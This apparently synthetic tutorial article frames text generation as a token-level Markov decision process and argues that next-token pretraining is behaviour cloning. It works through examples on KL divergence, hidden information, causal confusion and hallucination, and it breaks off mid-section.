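# Language modelling as a reinforcement learning problem, and why pretraining is imitation learning

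## Background: language models, decision processes and learning from demonstrations

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each way the text might continue. Chat assistants are language models with further training, and they write their answers one small piece at a time. Each piece becomes part of the text that the model continues next, so one can describe writing as a series of decisions in which each choice affects the later ones. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn, by trial and error, to make such decisions so as to collect as much reward as possible. In imitation learning, the program observes no rewards and copies someone else's recorded behaviour. Developers use both on language models, but the first and largest stage of training, which consists only of predicting existing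 text, is harder to classify.

### Predicting text

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It stays fixed while the model trains. Many tokenisers come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of documents and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a size that the designers chose in advance. The University of Washington lecture *Tokenization* presents such methods as a way to get the coverage of characters with the efficiency of whole words.

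Language models today have large vocabularies. Five of the six open models that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with *K2-Horizon* (2026) have about 250,000 possible tokens at every step. The sixth, which is small enough for a phone, has about 64,000 and needs more tokens for the same text. The length of a text in tokens therefore depends partly on the tokeniser, which matters for any argument that depends on how many steps a text takes.

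Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate text generation with the prompt "So long and thanks for". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a toy vocabulary of four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program randomly draws the next token from this distribution, say "all", appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws an end-of-text token. This process is called autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

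People who run a model often sharpen the distribution it learned in training before they sample from it. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. When the temperature is close to zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and the text becomes generic and repetitive.

The step-by-step probabilities also fix the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, for a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ,

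p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where the bar reads "given". Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place. Then the two-token continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. Nothing here is an approximation. Any distribution over whole texts splits up in this way, so a model loses no generality by predicting only one token at a time.

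Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to give higher probability to the tokens that real texts contain. The error is measured by the cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. If the next token is "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

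Cross-entropy compares a target distribution y with the model's distribution p by summing −y(w) log p(w) over every token w in the vocabulary. For a recorded text, y puts all its weight on the token that occurred, so the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. The probability of the whole text is the product of these token probabilities, so the losses add up to minus its logarithm. Minimising the average loss therefore means making the training texts, taken together, as probable as the model can make them. Nobody has to label the data, since the text supplies the correct token at every position.

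At position 100 of a training text, the model predicts the token from the 99 actual tokens before it, regardless of what it predicted at earlier positions. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training fast and stable. It can't be used during generation, because there is no real text beyond the prompt and the model has to continue its own output.

### Decisions and rewards

The standard formal description of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines it in terms of an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and returns a number r(s, a), the reward. "Markov" means that the state must include everything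 about the past that affects the future. A run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Lambert uses a thermostat as an example in *Lecture 1* of a course on the later stages of language model training. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is positive while the room stays near its target temperature. One possible policy is to heat whenever the temperature is below 70°F. A language model is also a policy if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

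Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is again a product:

P(τ | π) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The policy sets some of these factors and the environment sets the rest. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The expected return J(π) is the average of that sum over the trajectories that π produces, and the aim of reinforcement learning is to make it as large as possible:

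maximise over π:  J(π) = E_π[r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)].

(Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For texts, which do end, one can leave it out.)

The subscript on the E means that the average is taken over the states that π itself reaches, so changing the policy changes both what the agent does and which situations it meets. The reward is only a score, so a chess program that receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss is not told which moves it should have played and has to find them by trial and error.

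Someone also has to choose the reward, and they can choose badly. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. It is hard to see how one would define a reward for good driving or good prose at all.

### Learning from a demonstrator

Imitation learning avoids this problem. The learner tries to imitate another policy, called the demonstrator or expert, using a record of the states that policy met and the actions it took in them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets the problem in an MDP whose reward the learner never observes, and judges the learner by how close its expected return comes to the demonstrator's. The demonstrator can be any policy, so the "expert" need not perform well. The paper lists robotics, autonomous driving and autoregressive text generation among the applications.

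The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats learning from the record as an ordinary prediction problem, where the learner predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. The most basic version that Foster and colleagues describe picks the policy whose actions differ from the demonstrator's at the fewest recorded steps. Other measures of error can replace this count. Log loss is common in practice and suits a demonstrator who does not always take the same action in the same state.

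An early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevy van. *ALVINN*, his 1988 paper, describes how he trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct turn. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to use a person's driving instead of generated pictures, but he already saw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed to see how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake.

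*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a network that learned to steer a van from a human driver. The network takes in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passes it through five hidden units, and ends in 30 output units that represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove, the network trained with the current image as input and the person's current steering as the target. After five minutes of training at about 4 miles per hour, it could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not seen in training. In MDP terms, the image is the state (or as much of it as the camera captures), the steering direction is the action, the driver is the demonstrator, and there is no reward.

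Pomerleau had foreseen that a competent driver would stay in the middle of the road, so the raw recordings would contain no examples of a van returning after drifting towards the edge. An imperfect network will sometimes drift, and the image it then receives will be unlike anything in its training data. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and altered the steering direction to match. This gave 14 extra images for every real one. A related problem arose on long straight stretches, where training only on straight road would make the network forget how to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a varied stock of 200 recent scenes in the training set.

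Both troubles arise because, in behaviour cloning, the demonstrator determines which states the learner trains on. Teacher forcing puts a language model in a similar position, since it trains only on prefixes from real texts. Pomerleau's repair is hard to apply to language models because the correct steering for a van a metre off centre can be calculated from geometry, but no such formula gives the right next word after a muddled paragraph. Researchers disagree about whether small errors do grow over a long text.

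Comparing a learner with its demonstrator requires a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is the average of log p − log q over outcomes drawn from p. Suppose a driver turns left at a fork half the time and right otherwise, while the learner turns left with probability 0.9. The KL divergence from driver to learner is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same. The divergence from learner to driver is about 0.37, so the order matters and KL divergence is not strictly a distance.

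### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first stage, trains a model with randomly initialised parameters to predict the next token in a huge body of existing text, using teacher forcing and log loss. Lambert puts the usual amount of text at between 5 and more than 50 trillion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion, and pretraining took most of its compute. Motif Technologies reports about 12.5 trillion for its own model in *Motif 3* (2026). About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2-Horizon data are synthetic, generated by software pipelines rather than human writers, so the demonstrator there is partly a machine.

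Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the base model Llama 3.1 405B prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and John McCain, along with what looks like stray text from web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later training stages, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

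Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the next stage in the classic recipe, trains the base model on prompts paired with suitable responses. It uses the same log loss as pretraining and changes only the data.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which introduces an explicit reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model is trained on these comparisons to score responses. The language model is then trained to write responses that score well, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from checking the response, for example by testing whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

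Developers vary the order of SFT and reinforcement learning. Motif Technologies ran SFT first. From the resulting model, it trained six specialist models with reinforcement learning and a seventh with more SFT, then trained a single model to combine their abilities. For its largest model, the K2 Team continued next-token prediction on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. It then trained five specialists with reinforcement learning, merged their parameters, and ran SFT only at the end.

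SFT appears to be copying, whereas RLHF and RLVR score what the model itself has written. Mueller and Gao (2026) make the same distinction in *Post-training*, a set of Boston University lecture slides, where reinforcement learning means learning from experience and not from copying training data. By that standard, pretraining also looks like copying. But the log loss gives each token a number that is better when the model has predicted well, which resembles a reward. This raises the question of whether training a model to predict text is a matter of rewarding it or of having it copy.

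## How to describe text generation as states, actions and transitions

Before deciding whether pretraining trains a model through reward or imitation, we need to define the states, actions and transitions of text generation. The most common definition is the token-level MDP. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls it the autoregressive MDP and defines it without a reward, which suits pretraining.

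### The token-level MDP

The process has these parts:

- **Initial state.** A prompt x, which comes from some distribution over prompts. It may be empty, in which case the episode starts from blank text.
- **State.** The prompt and every token written so far: s_h = (x, a₁, …, a_{h−1}).
- **Action.** The next token, a_h, which can be any token in the vocabulary.
- **Transition.** Append the token: s_{h+1} = (s_h, a_h).
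- **End.** The episode ends when the action is the end-of-text token, or when the text reaches a maximum length.
- **Reward.** None.

The language model is the policy π(a_h | s_h).

The end-of-text token is an action like any other, so the policy helps determine the episode's length, or horizon. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with classical reinforcement learning, where the environment typically decides when an episode ends. Theorems about imitation usually assume that every episode has exactly H steps. One can meet that assumption by padding short texts with a special token, or by treating a finished text as an absorbing state, which no further action changes.

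Suppose, for example, that ten sentences in a collection begin "the cat sat on the". Seven continue with "mat", two with "sofa" and one with "roof", and each sentence ends after that word. Each word is one token, and we ignore punctuation. The initial state is blank text. The first action in all ten sentences is "the", which leads to the state "the". The next is "cat", which leads to "the cat", and so on for five steps. The tree of texts does not branch until the state "the cat sat on the", where it splits into three. Each branch ends one step later with the end-of-text token, so every sentence is an episode of seven actions. The demonstrator is the ten writers pooled together, and its policy at the branching state assigns probability 0.7 to "mat", 0.2 to "sofa" and 0.1 to "roof".

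The MDP contains many more states, including "The cat sat on the banana", which none of the ten writers reached. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁶ different three-token texts, so almost every state is missing from any training set and the model has to generalise from the few that are there.

### Why the process is Markov, deterministic and free of loops

The state here is the whole past, so the process is Markov by construction. If the state were only the last word, the two occurrences of "the" in each sentence would be the same state. Of the 20 occurrences of "the", 10 come before "cat", 7 before "mat", 2 before "sofa" and 1 before "roof". A policy that followed these frequencies could write "the cat sat on the cat sat on the mat". *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the state includes the whole prefix because the next token generally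 depends on all the tokens before it.

Transitions are deterministic because appending a given token to a given text has only one possible result. All the randomness is in the policy. In the formula for the probability of a trajectory, every factor that belongs to the environment after the initial state is therefore equal to one, and for a fixed prompt what remains is

P(τ | π) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_H | s_H).

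This is the chain rule for the probability of a text, in different symbols. The demonstrator writes "the cat sat on the mat" with probability 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

No state recurs within an episode, because each action makes the text one token longer. Only one sequence of actions leads from the prompt to any given state, because the state is a record of those actions. Rohatgi and colleagues call such a process "accretive". Most decision processes are not accretive. For example, players can reach the same chess position through different orders of moves, and a room with a thermostat returns to the same temperature many times a day.

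### Shorter states

The computation a standard model needs to read its whole prefix can grow with the square of the prefix's length, so programs often keep only a fixed window of text. This causes no problem if the episode ends when the window is full. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) sets up the process this way, with a row of C slots as the state and each action filling the first empty slot.

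When the oldest tokens drop out of the window, the state may no longer include everything that the writer's next choice depends on, although the window still changes predictably with each new token. Suppose an early page mentions that the cat is afraid of heights. A writer who remembers this will avoid "roof". Once that page has left the window, the state looks the same as it would in a story about a fearless cat, but the right next-token probabilities for the two stories differ. Rohatgi and colleagues mention this kind of mismatch, between a demonstrator who uses the full history and a learner who can't, as one source of misspecification. Some systems replace old text with a summary or erase intermediate working, as Yang and colleagues describe, so their transitions do more than append tokens.

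Yuan and Xie (2026) argue in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* that the full prefix contains too much information to use as the state. They first tested this on a simulated combination lock with ten positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A small network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while a second network that received the list of past actions had not reached the end after 800,000.

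Yuan and Xie then trained the language model Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm with two kinds of state. With the growing history as the state, it solved 2.5% of Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes around a warehouse) and 0.2% of Futoshiki puzzles (filling in a grid of numbers). With a compact state that the program updated after each action, it solved 76.1% of Sokoban puzzles and 75.0% of Futoshiki puzzles. On Sudoku the gain was smaller, from 92.3% to 97.1%.

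These differences are large, but they come from puzzles in which the current board is known to summarize the past completely. Yuan and Xie also trained a separate model to predict the next state. It is unclear what the equivalent of the board would be for a novel or a web page. Using the whole prefix as the state is wasteful, but it is a safe default because it leaves nothing out.

### Tokens, responses and turns as actions

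One can also treat a whole response as a single action. The prompt is then the only state in which the model acts, and the episode ends after one step, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. The usual reason for this choice, given in *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that the reward typically arrives only when the response is complete.

The token-level and response-level descriptions give each text the same probability. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) writes the response-level policy as the product of the token-level ones. The descriptions differ in the number of available actions, which is the size of the vocabulary at the token level and the number of possible responses at the response level. They also differ in where feedback can attach, because the response-level description is a bandit and has no intermediate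 steps at which to mark one token as good and the next as bad.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the token-level MDP developers use after pretraining is effectively a bandit, a problem with a single choice. Transitions are deterministic and each state only records earlier actions, so choosing tokens one by one amounts to choosing the whole answer at once. The reward comes at the end, and a popular algorithm called GRPO spreads it evenly over the tokens. They derive from these assumptions that GRPO reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, sorted into right and wrong. In their experiments on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, such fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO.

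The first half of this argument seems right, because when a tree has rewards only at its leaves, choosing a path is the same as choosing a leaf. The second half is about how one algorithm distributes a reward, which is not part of the MDP. The issue does not arise in pretraining either, where the recorded text supplies a separate target at every token, so the token is the natural unit there.

When a model talks to people or uses tools, it is often natural to treat each turn as one action. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repair software. Each action consists of some reasoning and a command. The environment runs the command and returns its output, and the state is the task description followed by all the actions and outputs so far.

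A token-level description can handle this too. In Yuan and Xie's formulation, the last token of a response triggers a longer transition, which appends that token and then the user's next message. Transitions within a turn are as simple as before, but those at the end of a turn are random, and nobody can write down their probabilities, because that would require a formula for what a user will say or whether a test will fail. The agent also may not have seen much of the relevant world, such as files it has not opened. For this reason, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes agents with a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state. Treating the whole history of actions and observations as the state makes the process Markov again, but the transition probabilities remain unknown.

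### Hidden decisions behind the tokens

It is odd to call each token a decision. A person who writes "on the mat" has probably decided something about the cat, and the word "the" just follows from English grammar. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BWArea Model*, propose that the real actions are hidden decisions and that the tokens are their results. (The name comes from Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two brain regions involved in language.)

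The system has three networks. An inverse dynamics model takes a prefix and the token that came next, and assigns the step one of 64 codes, which serve as the hidden actions. A language world model predicts the next token from the prefix and the codes. With 64 codes for 32,000 tokens, the codes cannot identify every token individually, so each has to represent something broader. These two networks train together on ordinary text. The third network, the policy, then learns by behaviour cloning to predict the code from the prefix alone. To generate text, the policy picks a code and the world model turns it into a token.

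In this scheme, some of the randomness moves from the policy into the environment. For the cat, one code might mean "somewhere indoors" and another "somewhere outdoors". If the policy picks "indoors" with probability 0.9, and the world model then writes "mat" with probability 7/9 and "sofa" with probability 2/9, "mat" has probability 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7, as before. The same texts appear with the same frequencies if the policy has only a single dummy action and the world model writes "mat", "sofa" and "roof" with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Jia and colleagues treat ordinary language models as this one-action case, the opposite extreme from the token-level MDP, which has one action for every token. The text alone doesn't determine how much of the randomness came from the writer's decisions. BWArea's designers settle this through the number of codes and the training objective.

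The experiments give the idea moderate support. Jia and colleagues trained BWArea on 30 billion tokens and compared it with an ordinary model of 1.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, BWArea scored 25.9% and the ordinary model 25.4%. Guessing gives 25%, so this comparison is weak evidence. After reinforcement learning on the codes, BWArea did better than ordinary models on 9 of 10 tasks, which included text adventure games. However, its three networks have about 2.7 billion parameters in total, so the systems were not the same size. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have tested BWArea and its successor, CoLA, only at moderate scale.

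*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) looks for hidden actions that last longer than one step. Its base models predict the actions of goal-directed agents. A second network steers the base models' internal activations, holding each steering signal for several steps before switching to another. On tasks made up of subtasks, reinforcement learning on these signals beat ordinary reinforcement learning fine-tuning.

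### What the description makes easier

In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent has to find out what its actions do. In single-turn text generation, the effect of each action is known exactly, so methods designed for deterministic MDPs apply, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out. It is also possible to return to any state by pasting in the prefix and to sample a hundred continuations from it, whereas Pomerleau's van could not be put back on the same stretch of path in exactly the same conditions for each trial.

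The same notation also describes the later stages of training. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, use these states, actions and transitions for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They add a reward that is one only at the last token, and only if the answer is correct, and zero otherwise. One can therefore compare pretraining with reinforcement learning by how each changes the same policy in the same process.

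Describing text generation this way also lets researchers use existing results and algorithms from imitation learning. Rohatgi and colleagues prove their results for imitation learning in general and treat text generation as a special case, in which next-token prediction is an instance of behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues train their software agents with DAgger, an older imitation method in which a teacher labels the states that the student reaches.

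### What it leaves out

Without a reward, the expected return J(π) is undefined, and nothing in the MDP makes one policy better than another. Judging whether "mat" was a good thing to write requires a reward, though we can measure how closely a model matches the writers without one.

The environment also does unusually little in text generation. When the van's network steered badly, the van moved towards the edge of the path and the camera image changed. But if a model writes a wrong sum, the transition appends it exactly as it would append the right one, so the mistake can affect the rest of the episode only through how the model continues.

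The token-level MDP's most awkward problem is that it treats every token after the prompt as an action, regardless of who or what produced it. In a forum post, for example, someone might type a command and paste the resulting error message. The person chose the command, but the computer produced the error, and a model that predicts the whole post learns to produce both. Even "mat" in "the cat sat on the mat" is ambiguous, because a novelist would make up where the cat sat, whereas someone captioning a photograph would report it.

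Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes this precise. Let h be the history, a the next action and o the observation that follows it. Then

p(a, o | h) = π(a | h) × p(o | h, a).

The first factor is a policy, and the second is a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to. If a record alternates between actions and observations, a model that predicts it token by token learns both factors from the same loss. If the record lists each observation before the action that led to it, the model learns to predict the outcome first and then infer the action. So whether the model acts as a policy or a world model depends on what it predicts and what it is given. Zhu cautions that a model that writes plausible continuations may still mispredict the effects of unfamiliar actions.

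Logs from software agents show which parts are actions and which are observations, so developers can train on the two differently. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model purely as a world model, which predicts what the environment will return given the history and an agent's action, such as a web search. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains one model in both roles, with a reinforcement learning loss on the action tokens and a prediction loss on selected observation tokens. Ordinary web text rarely comes with labels that separate actions from observations.

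The missing labels can cause real errors, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations*. Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from a record of the boxes opened and what was in them. In that record, opening a box always leads to a prize. Now the model has to choose, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It picks box 1 with probability one half. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still one half:

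P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½.

Here do(a) means that someone set the action from outside, without using the expert's knowledge, so the action carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues also imagine a fast-food chatbot that happens to generate the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats it as evidence about the menu. They propose treating text from outside as evidence and the model's own output as an intervention, which requires knowing which tokens the model generated. The error also disappears if the model can see what the expert saw, for instance if the prompt identifies the box that holds the prize.

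## How to show that the pretraining loss is imitation

In the token-level MDP, every training text is a recorded trajectory, and the people and programs that wrote the texts are the demonstrator. Pretraining is behaviour cloning if its loss is the one behaviour cloning would use on those trajectories. To prove that the losses match, we write out the probability of a recorded trajectory and drop the factors that the model cannot change.

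### From a recorded text to the loss

Take a text with tokens a₁, …, a_H, and let s_h be everything that comes before token a_h. The probability that the model π would have produced this trajectory τ is the familiar product of factors for the starting state, the transitions and the policy. Taking its logarithm gives a sum with three parts:

log P(τ | π) = log p(s₁) + Σ_h log P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h) + Σ_h log π(a_h | s_h).

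The first part concerns the starting state. In pretraining every text starts from blank, so p(s₁) is one and its logarithm is zero. The second part concerns the transitions, which are deterministic for text, so it is zero too. Only the third part is left. Changing the sign and adding up over all the training texts gives

L(π) = − Σ_texts Σ_h log π(a_h | s_h).

This is the loss for behaviour cloning with log loss if s_h is a state and a_h is the demonstrator's action in it, and the loss for next-token prediction if s_h is a prefix and a_h is the token that follows. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average that developers usually report, and doesn't change which model has the lowest loss.

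Deterministic transitions matter less here than one might expect, because the transition probabilities are the same for every policy we might compare. For example, nobody could write down the probability that a certain camera image would follow a certain turn of Pomerleau's van, but that probability depends on the van and the road, not on the policy. Foster and colleagues collect all such terms in a constant and ignore it. For text, the transitions are deterministic, so the constant is zero and the loss is exactly minus the log probability of the training texts.

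Researchers now generally accept this equivalence. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same sum and describe most language model training as imitation learning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models train.

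### What the loss measures

Let D(x) be the probability that the demonstrator writes the text x, and π(x) the probability that the model does. Over texts drawn from D, the average loss per text is

E_D[−log π(x)] = E_D[−log D(x)] + E_D[log D(x) − log π(x)].

This just subtracts log D(x) and adds it back. The first term on the right is the entropy of D, which measures how unpredictable the texts are even to someone who knows D perfectly. The second term is the KL divergence from D to π, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss means minimising the KL divergence, and the best possible model is an exact copy of the demonstrator.

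(A real training set is only a sample from D. A model that recited the sample would have a lower training loss than D itself, so developers also measure the loss on texts that they kept out of training.)

In the cat example, the ten writers differ only after "the cat sat on the". A model that matches their probabilities of 0.7 for "mat", 0.2 for "sofa" and 0.1 for "roof" has an average loss there of

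−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. This number is the entropy, so no model can have a lower average loss. The other six tokens of each sentence are certain, so a perfect copy has no loss on them.

A model that always writes "mat" has zero loss on seven sentences and infinite loss on the other three, because −ln 0 is infinite, so its average loss is infinite. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a real model can only come close to always writing "mat", but its average loss grows without limit as it does. The table compares four models at this state. The last column gives how often a word drawn from the model would differ from the word a writer chose.

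| Prediction for mat, sofa, roof | Average loss (nats) | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 46% |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 67% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.40 | 31% |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 30% |

If behaviour cloning only counted mismatches, the last model would score best. Under the log loss it scores worst, because it gives zero probability to what three of the ten writers wrote. So the measure of error determines whether behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's whole range of behaviour or only its most common action.

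There is still a gap between this result and the usual aim of imitation learning, which is to come close to the demonstrator's expected return under a reward that the learner never sees. Rohatgi and colleagues close it with an identity that holds whenever the state records the whole past, as it does for text. Consider every possible reward whose total per episode lies between 0 and 1, and pick the one under which the model falls furthest short of the demonstrator. The shortfall is then

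max over r: J(D) − J(π) = ½ Σ_x |D(x) − π(x)|,

which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For the model that always writes "mat", the distance is 0.3. The worst reward for it gives one point for "sofa" or "roof" and nothing for "mat", so that the writers average 0.3 and the model scores zero. If the reward were one point for "mat", the model would score 1 and the writers only 0.7. It is a bad copy, and whether it is also a bad writer depends on the reward.

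The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A model whose loss is close to the minimum therefore does almost as well as the demonstrator under every bounded reward, and nobody has to choose a reward to train it.

### Who the demonstrator is

The demonstrator doesn't have to be skilled at anything. For next-token prediction, Foster and colleagues allow it to be any distribution over sequences. In pretraining, that distribution combines the writing of everyone in the training set, weighted by how much of the text each person wrote. Some of them were joking or misinformed, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models can reproduce the factual errors in their training texts.

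The word probabilities for a pool of authors may not match those of any one author. Suppose five of the ten cat sentences come from children's books, whose authors always write "mat", and five from pet blogs, where two authors write "mat", two "sofa" and one "roof". The pooled probability of "mat" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, although neither group writes "mat" 70% of the time.

To write this in general, let θ stand for the kind of author, P(θ) for that kind's share of the texts, and D_θ for how such an author writes. Then

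D(a | s) = Σ_θ P(θ | s) × D_θ(a | s), where P(θ | s) is proportional to P(θ) × D_θ(s).

The weights P(θ | s) depend on the text so far, so a prompt changes which authors the model copies. Suppose the cat sentence follows an opening paragraph that a blogger is ten times as likely to write as a children's author is. The probability that the author is a blogger rises from 1/2 to 10/11, and the best predictions for "mat", "sofa" and "roof" become about 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18. A single policy can adjust its predictions this way because the state contains the whole prefix.

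Ortega and colleagues apply the same formula to language models. They note that nobody computes the right-hand side in practice, because there is no list of the kinds of author. Training fits the left-hand side directly, and a model that fits it well behaves as if it had inferred something about who is writing.

The model's own words also shift the weights. Once it has written "roof", the author can only be a blogger, and a good model will continue in a blogger's style. This usefully keeps the text consistent. But θ can stand for anything the author had and the reader does not, including knowledge of particular facts, and the same mechanism causes trouble when θ includes such knowledge.

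### Information that authors leave out

A doctor reads a thermometer and writes "The patient's temperature was 39.4". The note contains the result but not the thermometer, so a model continuing "The patient's temperature was" can only spread its probability over plausible readings. Sampling from that distribution produces one of these readings, worded as if someone had taken the measurement.

Leo Gao describes this problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let h be the hidden information. The probability of a text is P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h), so sampling a text is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random and then writing as an author who had observed it. Gao also points out that a person who knows a subject well seldom needs to ask about it, so a model that copies the person will ask just as seldom, even if it knows much less. Nothing in the output marks which statements rest on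 a guess, so the failure is easy to miss.

The mismatch can also go the other way, when the model has more information than the demonstrator. The model will then copy questions it doesn't need to ask and make less use of the answers than it could. A difference in skill can also cause a mismatch. Gao's example is a person who is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator. A model that is worse at arithmetic will copy this habit and use the calculator too rarely, even though it has seen the same numbers.

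Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambler with five slot machines to study what happens after the guess. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator has an exact model of this process but isn't told which machine is best.

Suppose the imitator chooses machine 3. If it treats that choice as the expert's, the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, rise sixfold, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other. If machine 3 then pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third, but the two updates together double them despite the loss. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the imitator got stuck on an inferior machine. When Ortega and colleagues treated its choices as interventions, which carry no information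 about the machines, it was playing the best machine most of the time by the end of all three runs. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic shows why the imitator gets stuck.

In the doctor's note, the equivalent is a model that writes "39.4" and then continues with a diagnosis and a prescription, as a doctor with a feverish patient would. Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias remains however flexible the model is and however many demonstrations it has, because the demonstrations depend on the hidden information.

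### How much of hallucination this explains

Researchers say a model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. Gao presents the hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of the problem. Kalai and colleagues offer a related explanation. The two explanations seem at first to conflict, because Gao says behaviour cloning produces miscalibrated models, while Kalai and colleagues say pretraining tends to produce calibrated ones.

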